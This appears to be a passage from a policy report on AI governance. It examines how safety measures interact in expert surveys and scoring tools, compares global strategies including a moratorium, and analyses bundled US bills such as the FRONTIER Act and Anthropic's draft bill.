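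The ratings also don't show how open weights affect the measures. None of the 27 measures was a general restriction on open weights, though one would have required a period of controlled access before a developer published them. But in comments on at least seven measures, including customer checks, limits on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the removal of dangerous knowledge, experts pointed out that the measures would be hard to apply to open models or easy to get around. The models covered by the survey probably included both GPT-4o, which was closed, and Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. An expert thinking of GPT-4o could reasonably rate these measures much higher than one thinking of Llama.

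### Measures that duplicate or need each other

Outside audits and outside checks on testing received similar ratings. In an audit, outsiders judge the model's safety, while in a check on testing, they examine how well the company ran its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model has ten dangerous flaws and each measure would find six. If both find the same six, the second measure adds nothing, but if they overlap as little as possible, together they find all ten. An expert could give the same two ratings in either case.

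Three of the eight recommended measures are checks on a model before release. A government that adopted all eight might get three useful layers of protection, or it might repeat much the same check three times. The number of measures on a list also depends on how finely its compilers divide the subject. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts proposals from 13 documents and puts 127 of them, or 15%, under testing and auditing, the most common category, but it notes that several other categories, such as risk management and outside access to models, also involve testing.

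Other measures depend on each other. Uuk and colleagues describe the ban on high-stakes uses as requiring "know-your-customer" procedures, in which a developer checks who its customers are. Experts rated these checks separately and gave them relatively low marks. About 9% called them infeasible, the highest share for any measure. If a legislator adopted the ban but dropped the checks because of their low rating, developers would have little idea who was breaking the ban.

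Audits may have a similar weakness. Before the main survey, Uuk and colleagues asked 15 people at a conference to rate an earlier list. One commented that audits are powerful only if somebody has defined an acceptable level of risk and will stop the release of models that fail. On that view, an audit's value depends on something like the risk thresholds lower down the table.

One question in the main survey asked experts to choose the ten measures that would work best together. Nearly two-thirds included outside audits. The ban on high-stakes uses ranked higher in these combinations than it did individually, while access for outside researchers ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the ban may work better alongside other measures, but say the differences might only reflect inconsistent answers to a complicated survey.

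Each expert chose ten measures from 27, one of 8,436,285 possible combinations. The researchers can't easily tell whether an expert thought carefully about how the measures fit together or listed ten favorites.

### What later surveys have added

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger survey in late 2025, with 272 experts. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. The experts rated 24 risks instead of individual measures. If nobody took additional precautions, they thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With "pragmatic mitigations," only five did. (A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second is a far lower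 bar.)

The experts expected the precautions to help, but their answers can't show which precautions would account for the benefit. Saeri and colleagues asked only about a whole package, while Uuk and colleagues asked only for ratings of individual measures. Combining the two surveys doesn't solve the problem, because they covered different risks, used different scales and asked different experts.

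Another Delphi survey, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), had experts rank priorities for European AI policy, such as making advanced systems safe and keeping regulation from stifling innovation. Ranking forces people to choose, which is useful when money or political attention is limited. But it doesn't show whether progress on one priority would make another easier to achieve.

Some newer methods also account for whether a measure is likely to pass. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, combines adoption and expected effectiveness in one score. A license for frontier models scores poorly because it doesn't pass, although the benchmark's designers expect it would work. This is useful, but a score for the license alone can't show whether it would pass alongside something more popular, as Stockholm's congestion charge did.

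*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes weighing harm reduction against expert estimates of cost and the views of the public. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, to find a varied set of options. Such a search can find good packages only if someone estimates how the options affect one another and includes those effects in the scores.

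### The question to add

To find how two measures interact, a survey needs each expert to estimate the risk with neither measure, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. A simpler version would ask how much outside checks on company testing would reduce the risk if the law already required outside audits, and how much they would reduce it if it didn't. Researchers could then compare the answers.

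Experts can answer conditional questions of this kind. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that risk would change if language models gained certain abilities or various safeguards were in force. According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

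Suppose an expert starts from a risk of 1.5% and thinks that audits alone would reduce it to 0.9%, checks on testing alone would also reduce it to 0.9%, and both together would reduce it to 0.8%. (These three figures are invented.) The interaction formula gives 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1.5 = +0.5 percentage points, which means that the measures largely duplicate each other. If the expert's answer for both together were 0.1%, the result would be −0.2 points, and the measures would reinforce each other.

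The 27 measures make 351 pairs, too many to ask about thoroughly. If 76 experts each judged five pairs, every pair would get about one answer. If researchers chose a dozen pairs that seemed likely to interact, each would get about 32. They could also ask every expert two easier questions about the full list: which measures would be nearly useless without another, and which could the government drop if another were in force? The answers would still be opinions, and experts may be worse at judging combinations than single measures. But if experts disagreed about a specific pair, researchers could at least investigate it.

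### Scoring the text of a policy

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score the wording of policies. They wanted to replace arguments between two camps with a picture of the several goals that a policy may serve. They built their instrument as follows:

1. They chose five attributes, or policy goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy.
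2. They wrote a rubric for each attribute, with 31 lines in all, and gave every line a weight. Testing counts for 25% of the safety score, for example, and whistleblower protection for 10%. Interviews with 24 experts helped them revise the rubrics.
3. They collected 91 model policies, mostly American, and divided them into 1,854 overlapping passages of about 200 words.
4. They looked for words that were common in one group of policies and rare in the others, such as "export" for national security and "workforce" for industrial policy.
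5. They used a program to find the main topics in each group, and compared these with the rubrics.
6. They used a language model to turn every passage and rubric line into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were.
7. They had six commercial language models score some of the same policies with the same rubrics.

The sixth step produces the scores. For two embeddings a and b, the similarity is

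cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For each rubric line, Carvão and colleagues keep only the most similar passage in the policy. They then apply the weights and report the result on a scale from 0 to 100. Repeating a provision therefore adds little to a policy's score, but a single passage can raise the score on several lines.

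The scores measure how much a policy emphasizes a subject. Carvão and colleagues say the scores don't measure effectiveness, and that the method can't tell whether a provision promotes something, restricts it or grants an exemption from it. A law that requires safety tests and a law that forbids states from requiring them could get similar scores for testing. This seriously limits the scores' use for comparing a strict federal law with a preemption bill.

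Carvão and colleagues' main finding was that the attributes overlap within documents. The 20 policies chosen as models of safety and security averaged 53.3 for safety and 54.7 for national security. The EU's AI Act scored 61.4 for safety and 52.9 for national security. Some of the interviewed experts wanted less overlap between the categories, but Carvão and colleagues regard the overlap as a discovery about AI policy, since protection against cyberattacks serves both safety and national security.

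They are probably right about cybersecurity, but the method itself produces some of the overlap. Both rubrics have a line about cybersecurity, and the embeddings tend to push scores toward the middle of the scale. The AI provisions of an American defense act scored 49.3 for antitrust, almost as much as the EU's Digital Markets Act (50.3), which is mainly about the market power of large platforms. DeepSeek's model gave the defense act zero, which seems more plausible.

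By contrast, Carvão and colleagues say the commercial models reduce complicated policies to one theme. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the Digital Markets Act 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy, which their own instrument scored at 39.2. But their prompt included at most 35,000 characters of a policy, so the commercial models may have missed later sections of long laws. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

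Even a perfect version of the instrument would identify overlap between goals rather than interaction between measures. Two cybersecurity duties may serve both safety and national security and still duplicate each other. One interviewed expert warned that several provisions might counteract one another, and that a rubric with many lines could encourage governments to intervene too much. A bill with a provision for every line will look thorough even if the provisions don't work together.

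### Scoring a country's whole portfolio

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to judging a package. It proposes scoring a country's portfolio, meaning all the official laws, strategies, guidance, budgets and mandates that count on a stated date. This avoids judging a country by its most famous law. Britain, for example, has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators.

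The framework has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and economic and social effects. It divides the criteria into smaller questions. Evaluators score each question from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a detailed provision) and cite the text that supports the score. If they can't tell whether a provision exists, they leave the question out instead of giving it a 1. Prabhakar and colleagues merged questions that would have counted the same provision twice.

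That rule removes some duplication from the scoring, but it doesn't show whether two different provisions do the same job. The overall score is a weighted average, so it doesn't account for interactions between criteria. Each category counts for 20%, and institutional capacity is one of six equally weighted criteria under feasibility. Raising its score from 1 to 5 therefore adds about 0.13 points (0.20 × 1/6 × 4), whether the new regulator has a strong law to enforce or no law at all.

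Prabhakar and colleagues know that weaknesses can affect one another, and leave it to evaluators to explain how in writing. This is reasonable, since a formula that included every interaction among 25 criteria would be unworkable. The team hasn't yet scored a complete portfolio. To illustrate the scoring, they rated three policies on legal force alone, giving 5 each to the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, and 2 to Singapore's voluntary framework. They stress that the Singaporean guidance may still describe good practice more clearly than a vague statute.

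A writer on an online forum had already made a broader, rougher attempt in 2026, scoring 21 laws, declarations, voluntary frameworks and company policies against 29 kinds of risk. A document scored 0 if it didn't mention the risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it had specific provisions, and 3 if it also had a means of enforcement. The 609 scores averaged 0.64. Coverage was best for keeping AI systems under control, at 1.04, and worst for economic risks, at 0.30.

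The low average doesn't show that governments have neglected most risks. If one law dealt with a risk thoroughly and the other 20 documents ignored it, the average for that risk would be 3/21, or 0.14, even though people covered by the law might be well protected. Adding a declaration on another subject would lower the average further without making anyone less safe. It would make more sense to group the documents that apply in the same place and score each group as a whole.

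Even then, the highest score in each place could be misleading. The writer gave Anthropic's safety policy an average of 2.3 for control of AI systems, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. (The writer also says that no company policy scored 3 on anything, which can't be right if one averaged 2.3.) Anthropic's policy is detailed but voluntary, and the audits under Illinois's SB 315 only check that a company follows its own plan. Each looks weak on its own, but together they could put outside pressure on a company to keep detailed promises, though they could also give it a reason to promise less.

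## What is learned by comparing whole strategies and national policy mixes?

Controls on advanced chips could help the United States win a race to build powerful AI, or help an international agency stop everyone from racing. Someone who rated the controls in isolation would have to guess which plan they belonged to. This is the best argument for judging packages as a whole. Some researchers do this by comparing broad strategies under different assumptions about the future, and others by comparing the policies governments have adopted and looking for combinations associated with success.

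### Three strategies

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three plans for governing transformative AI, which it defines as systems that could fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

Under cooperative development, governments use national laws and international agreements to keep trustworthy developers ahead of reckless ones. The trustworthy developers use their lead to build defenses, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases. The goal is to have these defenses ready before dangerous AI spreads, on the assumption that it eventually will.

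Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to build safe AI first. It then uses its dominance to keep others from having dangerous systems.

Under a global moratorium, governments cap the computing power anyone may use to train AI, control chip sales and monitor one another. They lift the cap once researchers know how to continue development safely.

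In the report's terms, a moratorium is a pause with strict rules, while the other two strategies both favor building AI but differ over who should be in charge. None has an explicit policy on open weights. SammyDMartin and colleagues treat the publication of weights, like leaks and copying, as one of several factors that determine how fast AI spreads. A critic replied online that any coherent plan must include a policy for published models that run on personal computers. The complaint is fair, because governments have some influence over whether companies publish weights.

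### Which strategy suits which future?

The comparison depends mainly on two unknowns, how hard it will be to align transformative AI and how many years remain before it arrives. The difficulty of alignment is rated on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, today's training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, experimental methods work, such as reading a model's internal states. At levels 8 to 10, developers need fundamentally new ideas, or the problem has no solution.

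This table simplifies the original chart.

| Alignment | Extremely short (about 2027) | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Moratorium or strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development, or strategic advantage at levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative development |
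| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If alignment is very hard, winning the race to build advanced AI is worthless, because the winner can't control what it has built. If alignment is easy but time is short, the main dangers are misuse and hostile rivals, and a single well-run project can respond faster than a group of competing companies. If advanced AI is decades away, ordinary laws and treaties have time to work, and researchers may find safer kinds of AI.

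The chart assumes the reader has no prior preference among the strategies and that all three are possible. SammyDMartin and colleagues think cooperative development would be the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest. They recommend cooperative development as the default when the future is unclear, because a government can tighten its rules into a moratorium later, while an arms race is very hard to stop.

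The two unknowns depend partly on which strategy a government chooses. Racing shortens the timeline and a moratorium lengthens it, so a government can't just find its column and read off the best strategy. A moratorium might also make alignment easier by giving researchers more time. The analysis covers some of this, including the possibility that an early race could bring dangerous AI sooner without securing a lead.

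It also contains a good example of a package that may be worse to adopt in part than not at all. Suppose governments slow the most careful developers but never get the monitoring or foreign participation that a moratorium needs. The careful developers then have less time to build defenses before reckless ones catch up, which undermines cooperative development. If the careful developers are also the Western leaders, this undermines strategic advantage too. Someone who supports a moratorium could sensibly oppose adopting this part alone, for the reason Lipsey and Lancaster gave about economic reforms.

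### Does a modest chance of hard alignment settle the matter?

One commenter objected that each cell of the chart assumes a known difficulty of alignment, when nobody knows how hard alignment is. A moratorium would delay some benefits if alignment turned out to be easy, but going ahead would be a far worse mistake if it turned out to be hard, because it could kill everyone. The commenter concluded that even a modest chance of hard alignment favors a moratorium.

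An example with invented numbers shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a catastrophe counts as 100 points of harm and the delay from a successful moratorium counts as 2. If there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard, and going ahead would cause a catastrophe in that case and no harm otherwise, the expected harm of going ahead is 10. That is five times the harm of the moratorium, even though alignment is probably easy.

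The commenter made one exception, for a moratorium with a reasonable chance of preventing safe AI forever. If that chance were also 10%, and the permanent loss counted as 100 points, the moratorium's expected harm would be 11.8 (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2), slightly worse than going ahead. People who think a future without advanced AI would still be quite good would count the loss as far fewer than 100 points.

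An author of the analysis pointed to another exception, a moratorium that half succeeds. Suppose the attempt breaks down and leaves less careful developers in front, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If q is the probability that the moratorium holds, its expected harm is

2q + 30(1 − q),

which is below 10 only if q is more than about 71%. If a breakdown left the risk at 10%, where it started, the attempt would be worthwhile at any q above zero. The objection therefore fails when a broken moratorium is much more dangerous than none and breakdown is fairly likely. A moratorium that governments never adopt does little harm beyond the wasted effort, so the danger comes from partial adoption.

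Participants in the same discussion disagreed about how likely a breakdown is. One thought enforcement would require governments to monitor personal computers worldwide, and stopping large training runs would cause a minor delay at best. Another compared controlling chips to controlling pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals use to make methamphetamine. The first replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets through, and that one leak could be fatal if it helped somebody make a biological weapon. That reply is strongest if a few chips are enough to build something catastrophic, because inspectors would have far fewer places to watch if it still took a huge data center.

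The author who defended the chart conceded that a full calculation, with probabilities for every difficulty and timeline, would probably favor a moratorium more than the chart does. The chart therefore shows what would be best if we knew the difficulty and timeline, but it is a poor guide to what to do when we don't know them.

### The timelines two years later

In December 2024, SammyDMartin and colleagues used 2027 as an example of an extremely short timeline. It is now a mainstream forecast among people who worry about AI risk. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company with this technology would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at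 virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone closer to the one in the chart.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a research nonprofit, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report as proprietary. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap between the forecasts and reality is growing. These are good reasons to doubt that 2027 is certain, but they don't make the column for more than 20 years look plausible.

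The debate has therefore moved to the left side of the table, where cooperative development disappears. The 2024 analysis listed the researcher Paul Christiano as a supporter of cooperative development. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, was calling for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half. By his test, a strategy is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback if development takes longer. Each of the three strategies has trouble with this test. Starting with cooperative development and switching later requires time to switch. A moratorium requires time for governments to agree, and a race begun in expectation of 2027 is hard to stop if no such system has arrived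 by then.

The analysis contains a partial answer. Governments could agree in advance on a global conditional pause, a moratorium that would begin when a warning sign appears, such as AI that can fully automate AI research. But if the forecasts for 2027 are right, governments would have to finish the agreement within about a year.

### How to find combinations that go with success

The strategy comparison rests on its authors' judgment, since nobody has tried any of the three plans in full. National policies offer some real data. A common way to compare whole policy mixes is qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies necessary conditions, without which an outcome never occurs, and sufficient combinations of conditions, with which it always occurs.

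Here are six imaginary countries.

| Country | Promotes innovation | Has binding rules | Provides public computing | High AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | No | No |
| F | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the three policies (innovation, binding rules and public computing) is necessary, because countries A, B and C each succeed without a different one, and none is sufficient, because D, E and F each have only one and fail. Any two seem to be enough. But no country has all three, so an analyst who concludes that innovation and binding rules are enough "with or without public computing" has to assume that a country with all three would also succeed.

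This pattern can arise even if the policies do not reinforce one another. Suppose that investment is zero without any of the three policies, that each policy adds $6 billion regardless of the others, and that "high" means at least $10 billion. Country D then gets $6 billion and country A gets $12 billion, which produces the table above. The interaction between innovation and binding rules is 12 − 6 − 6 + 0 = 0. Because the table records only whether investment reaches $10 billion, separate effects that add up can look like a combination that works only as a whole.

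Researchers often use a "fuzzy" version of the method, which gives every case a score from 0 to 1 on each condition. A country that scores 0.8 on innovation and 0.6 on rules scores 0.6, the lower of the two, on the combination. The usual test of sufficiency is

consistency = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is case i's score on the combination and yᵢ its score on the outcome. The result is 1 if no case scores higher on the combination than on the outcome.

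*How Can Artificial Intelligence Policies Promote the Sustainable Enhancement of Regional Science* (2026) applies this version to 25 Chinese provinces. The researchers counted how often 51 policy documents mentioned eight tools, such as research funding, training and regulation, and compared the counts with an index of how competitive each province's AI industry was. No tool met the threshold for being necessary (consistency above 0.9), but five combinations met the threshold for being sufficient (at least 0.80). In two of these, infrastructure and public funding could replace each other, which suggests that a province might not need both.

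Eight tools make 256 possible combinations, far more than 25 provinces can cover, and the researchers let a single province represent a combination. One of the index's six indicators is "government response capacity", so an active government may raise its province's score directly, whether or not its policies help any company. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't precisely estimate what each tool contributes.

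### Eight jurisdictions and 72 documents

Zhang and Khanam (2026) make similar claims about national policy in *Rethinking AI Governance*. They scored 72 documents from eight leading AI jurisdictions, dated from 2016 to 2025, on six dimensions of governance. No single dimension was necessary or sufficient for a strong AI industry. But policies that both presented AI as an opportunity for innovation and contained substantial regulation were consistently sufficient for high private investment, in countries with quite different institutions. They conclude that the coherence of the mix matters more than any individual policy.

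If this is right, both familiar packages leave something out. It would count against the accelerationists' belief that strict rules drive investment away, and give governments a reason to stop treating innovation and regulation as opposites. The evidence is suggestive but too thin for so broad a conclusion.

Six yes-or-no dimensions make 64 combinations, so eight jurisdictions, counted once each, leave at least 56 without an example. With so few cases, patterns can also arise by chance. Suppose that four of the eight jurisdictions have high investment and that each pair of dimensions occurs together in two of the eight. If investment were unrelated to policy, the chance that both of those jurisdictions had high investment would be 6/28, or about 21%. There are 15 pairs of dimensions, so about three would appear sufficient for high investment by chance. The variety of countries in the sample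 makes chance a little less likely as an explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The result also depends on what counts as high investment. Prabhakar and colleagues cite 2024 figures of $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. A threshold of $4 billion puts all three in the high-investment group, although the American figure is 24 times the British one, while a threshold of $10 billion leaves only the United States in it. "Substantial regulation" is equally hard to define. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and many of its binding rules come from the states, so its score could depend heavily on which documents are among the 72.

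Causation may run from industry to policy, because a country with a large AI industry has more to regulate, more experts to help write the rules and more reason to praise innovation. Wealth, good universities and a large market could also produce both the investment and the policies. American private AI investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than two and a half times the 2024 figure, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Few people would give the federal government's change of direction on AI policy in January 2025 most of the credit for a worldwide boom.

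And investment isn't safety. A mix that attracts money to frontier development might be a success for Andreessen Horowitz and a disaster for PauseAI. Coherence has the same problem, because a government can pursue growth very coherently while neglecting everything else. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, found something like this when they mapped the goals of national AI strategies against the tools meant to achieve them. The most coherent strategies had strong links between economic goals and innovation funding, while a common weakness was a poor match between ethical goals and regulation. (They give their sample as "15-20" strategies, so the finding is only a rough one.)

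### Which part did the work?

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't support the claim that coherence matters more than any single policy. In the imaginary table, no policy is enough by itself, yet each could be adding its $6 billion whether or not the others are in place. A government that wanted to copy country A and drop the most expensive part would need to know what each part contributes.

Comparing mixes can answer that question only if two cases differ in a single respect. Countries A and D differ only in their binding rules, so the rules would explain why A succeeds and D doesn't. But real countries differ in dozens of ways at once. The same difficulty kept researchers from separating the effect of Britain's carbon price from the effects of its other climate policies.

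Studying one type of policy in many countries has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues estimated how innovation policies in 42 countries affected the work of AI scientists, and found that the policies encouraged riskier and more exploratory inventions. A finance minister can use this result directly because it concerns a single component of the policy mix. But an average across 42 countries doesn't show whether the policies work better alongside strict rules. Estimating the effect separately for countries with and without such rules would measure that interaction, which comparisons of whole mixes can only suggest.

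The three global strategies cannot be compared in this way because the world can try only one of them at a time. If a moratorium succeeded, it would be hard to tell whether the chip controls, the inspections or the fear that led governments to sign it was responsible.

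## What happens when legislators must accept or reject a bundle?

Researchers who compare national policy mixes struggle to tell which part of a mix caused the results. Legislators have a similar problem before a law passes. They can often amend a bill before the final vote, but that vote covers everything in it, so they must accept the parts they dislike or give up the parts they want.

### Why bills combine measures

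One reason is vote trading. For example, a legislature with three blocs of equal size might consider a testing duty for AI developers and the preemption of state AI laws. The invented numbers below show how much each bloc thinks it would gain or lose. The measures don't interact, so the last column is the sum of the other two.

| Bloc | Testing duty | Preemption | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI safety | +5 | −2 | +3 |
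| Friendly to the AI industry | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Prefers to leave AI to the states | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the legislature voted on the measures separately, each would lose by two blocs to one, but the bundle wins by two to one. The trade looks worthwhile here, because the three blocs gain 4 points in total. If the third bloc lost 4 points from each measure instead of 1, the total would be −2, yet every bloc would vote as before. So we can't tell from the vote whether the bundle was worth passing.

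Sponsors can also add something for each group whose support they need. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, or GAAIA. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it also included provisions from several bipartisan bills, on subjects such as workforce training, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centers.

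But each added provision can create opponents as well as supporters. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft.

A third method is to attach an unpopular measure to a bill that has to pass, such as a budget or the annual defense bill. A senator who would lose 5 points from the measure but 50 if the budget failed will vote for both. Legislators can also attach measures that have wide support. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a push to put stricter chip export controls into this year's defense bill.

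### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill contained a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Because the bill passed by one vote, a no vote from her would have defeated it.

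The Senate then voted on the moratorium separately and removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It passed the rest of the bill the same day by 51 to 50.

The House vote clearly hid some opposition to the moratorium, but the Senate vote made that opposition look larger than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. So even a separate vote may not show exactly what legislators think of a measure.

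Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium because it offered nothing in return. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* quotes his warning that, without a federal plan, it would be "the worst of both worlds," with states unable to act and no national policy. The main proposals in Congress in 2026 have offered federal rules in exchange for preemption.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

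Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, judged the two halves of the GAAIA separately and then together. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, but concluded that its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written."

In July, Obernolte and Trahan took the rules for frontier developers out of the larger draft and introduced them as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Its preemption is narrower than the draft's but no longer has a three-year limit. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott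 Peters defends it as a targeted bill with uniform standards.

The Senate tried a similar trade. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) describes a draft that paired preemption of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

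Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Drawing on Politico's report, Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describe the bill's main provisions. The table combines their descriptions with the readings of Bullock and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on his blog, thezvi.

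| Provision | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | The Commerce Department must set minimum standards for companies' safety plans within 180 days and review them every year | Almost none |
| Power to halt a model | The Commerce Secretary can order a halt, and a court can review it later | The department must ask a federal judge to order a halt |
| Independent evaluators | They need a government license | They register with the department but need no license |
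| Preemption | State duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | The same three areas, and apparently state orders that suspend a model |

Both proposals set the threshold for a halt at an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They also require evaluators to report such a risk within 72 hours, and they cover models that a company uses only internally.

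Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the standards for safety plans as they learned more, without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. This matters in a field that changes so quickly, but it gives whoever runs the department a lot of discretion. Oddly, officials could raise the 10^26 computing threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't extend the law to a dangerous model that took less computing power to train.

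The Commerce Secretary could halt a model with a provisional order after only a preliminary finding of imminent risk. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing at the department but could go to court only with a constitutional claim. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it for as long as the risk remained. A judge could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. In this report's terms, this power is a conditional pause for a single model, because each order would have to state the conditions for ending it.

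An official who wanted to punish a company could use this procedure to halt its model for 45 days, then let the order lapse before a judge could consider the evidence. Anthropic's draft prevents this by requiring a judge to approve the halt first, but an emergency halt could then take longer and would be harder to get.

The FRONTIER Act would also restrain the government by making the act's procedure the only one that any federal official, including the President, could use to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, officials used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. If the act had been law then, that order might have been unenforceable, depending on the officials' reasons for it.

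An emergency order probably wouldn't reach copies of published weights, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. The bill doesn't restrict open weights directly, but it lists releasing weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment and a public report.

The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions were adequate, with a report at least every six months. The department could revoke an evaluator's license if models it had approved proved poorly protected. Losing the license would be the main penalty for careless work, because the bill makes evaluators immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Bullock thinks Anthropic's draft has better rules on evaluators' access to information, but he criticizes its lack of licensing. He expects unlicensed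 evaluators to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. "New" could mean duties that states create after the act passes, or any duty that goes beyond the act, including those in existing state laws. The second reading could leave a gap in enforcement. The preemption clause has no start date, so it would presumably apply immediately, but companies wouldn't have to publish their safety plans for a year. During that year, neither the states nor the federal government could enforce a duty to publish a plan. The licensed evaluators would probably start even later.

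### Disagreements about the provisions

Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and credited the company with proposing more than its rivals had. But he thought that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and on halting models, and that new bills should go further because political support for safety had grown since July.

He also saw a respectable reason for those weaknesses. Someone who takes safety seriously but distrusts the executive branch might want to limit the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic has grounds for that distrust, since CNA reports that the administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and that the suspension in June lasted nearly three weeks.

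Calvin was harsher. He found some parts sensible but thought the draft would leave people less protected from catastrophe than they are now. His reason depends on two provisions together. One appears to stop states and their courts from suspending a model to protect their citizens. The other makes it very hard for the federal government to do so. The Commerce Department would have to show why no alternative would prevent the disaster, and the judge would have to weigh the harm a halt would do to the developer.

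The effect of each measure depends on the other. A federal power that is hard to use does little harm if states keep their own powers, and taking power away from states does less harm if the federal power is strong. Together, the two measures could leave nobody able to stop a dangerous model in time. States are already trying to use their powers. Mowshowitz notes that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against testing more advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Anthropic's clause might have blocked such a request.

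### Is the trade worth making?

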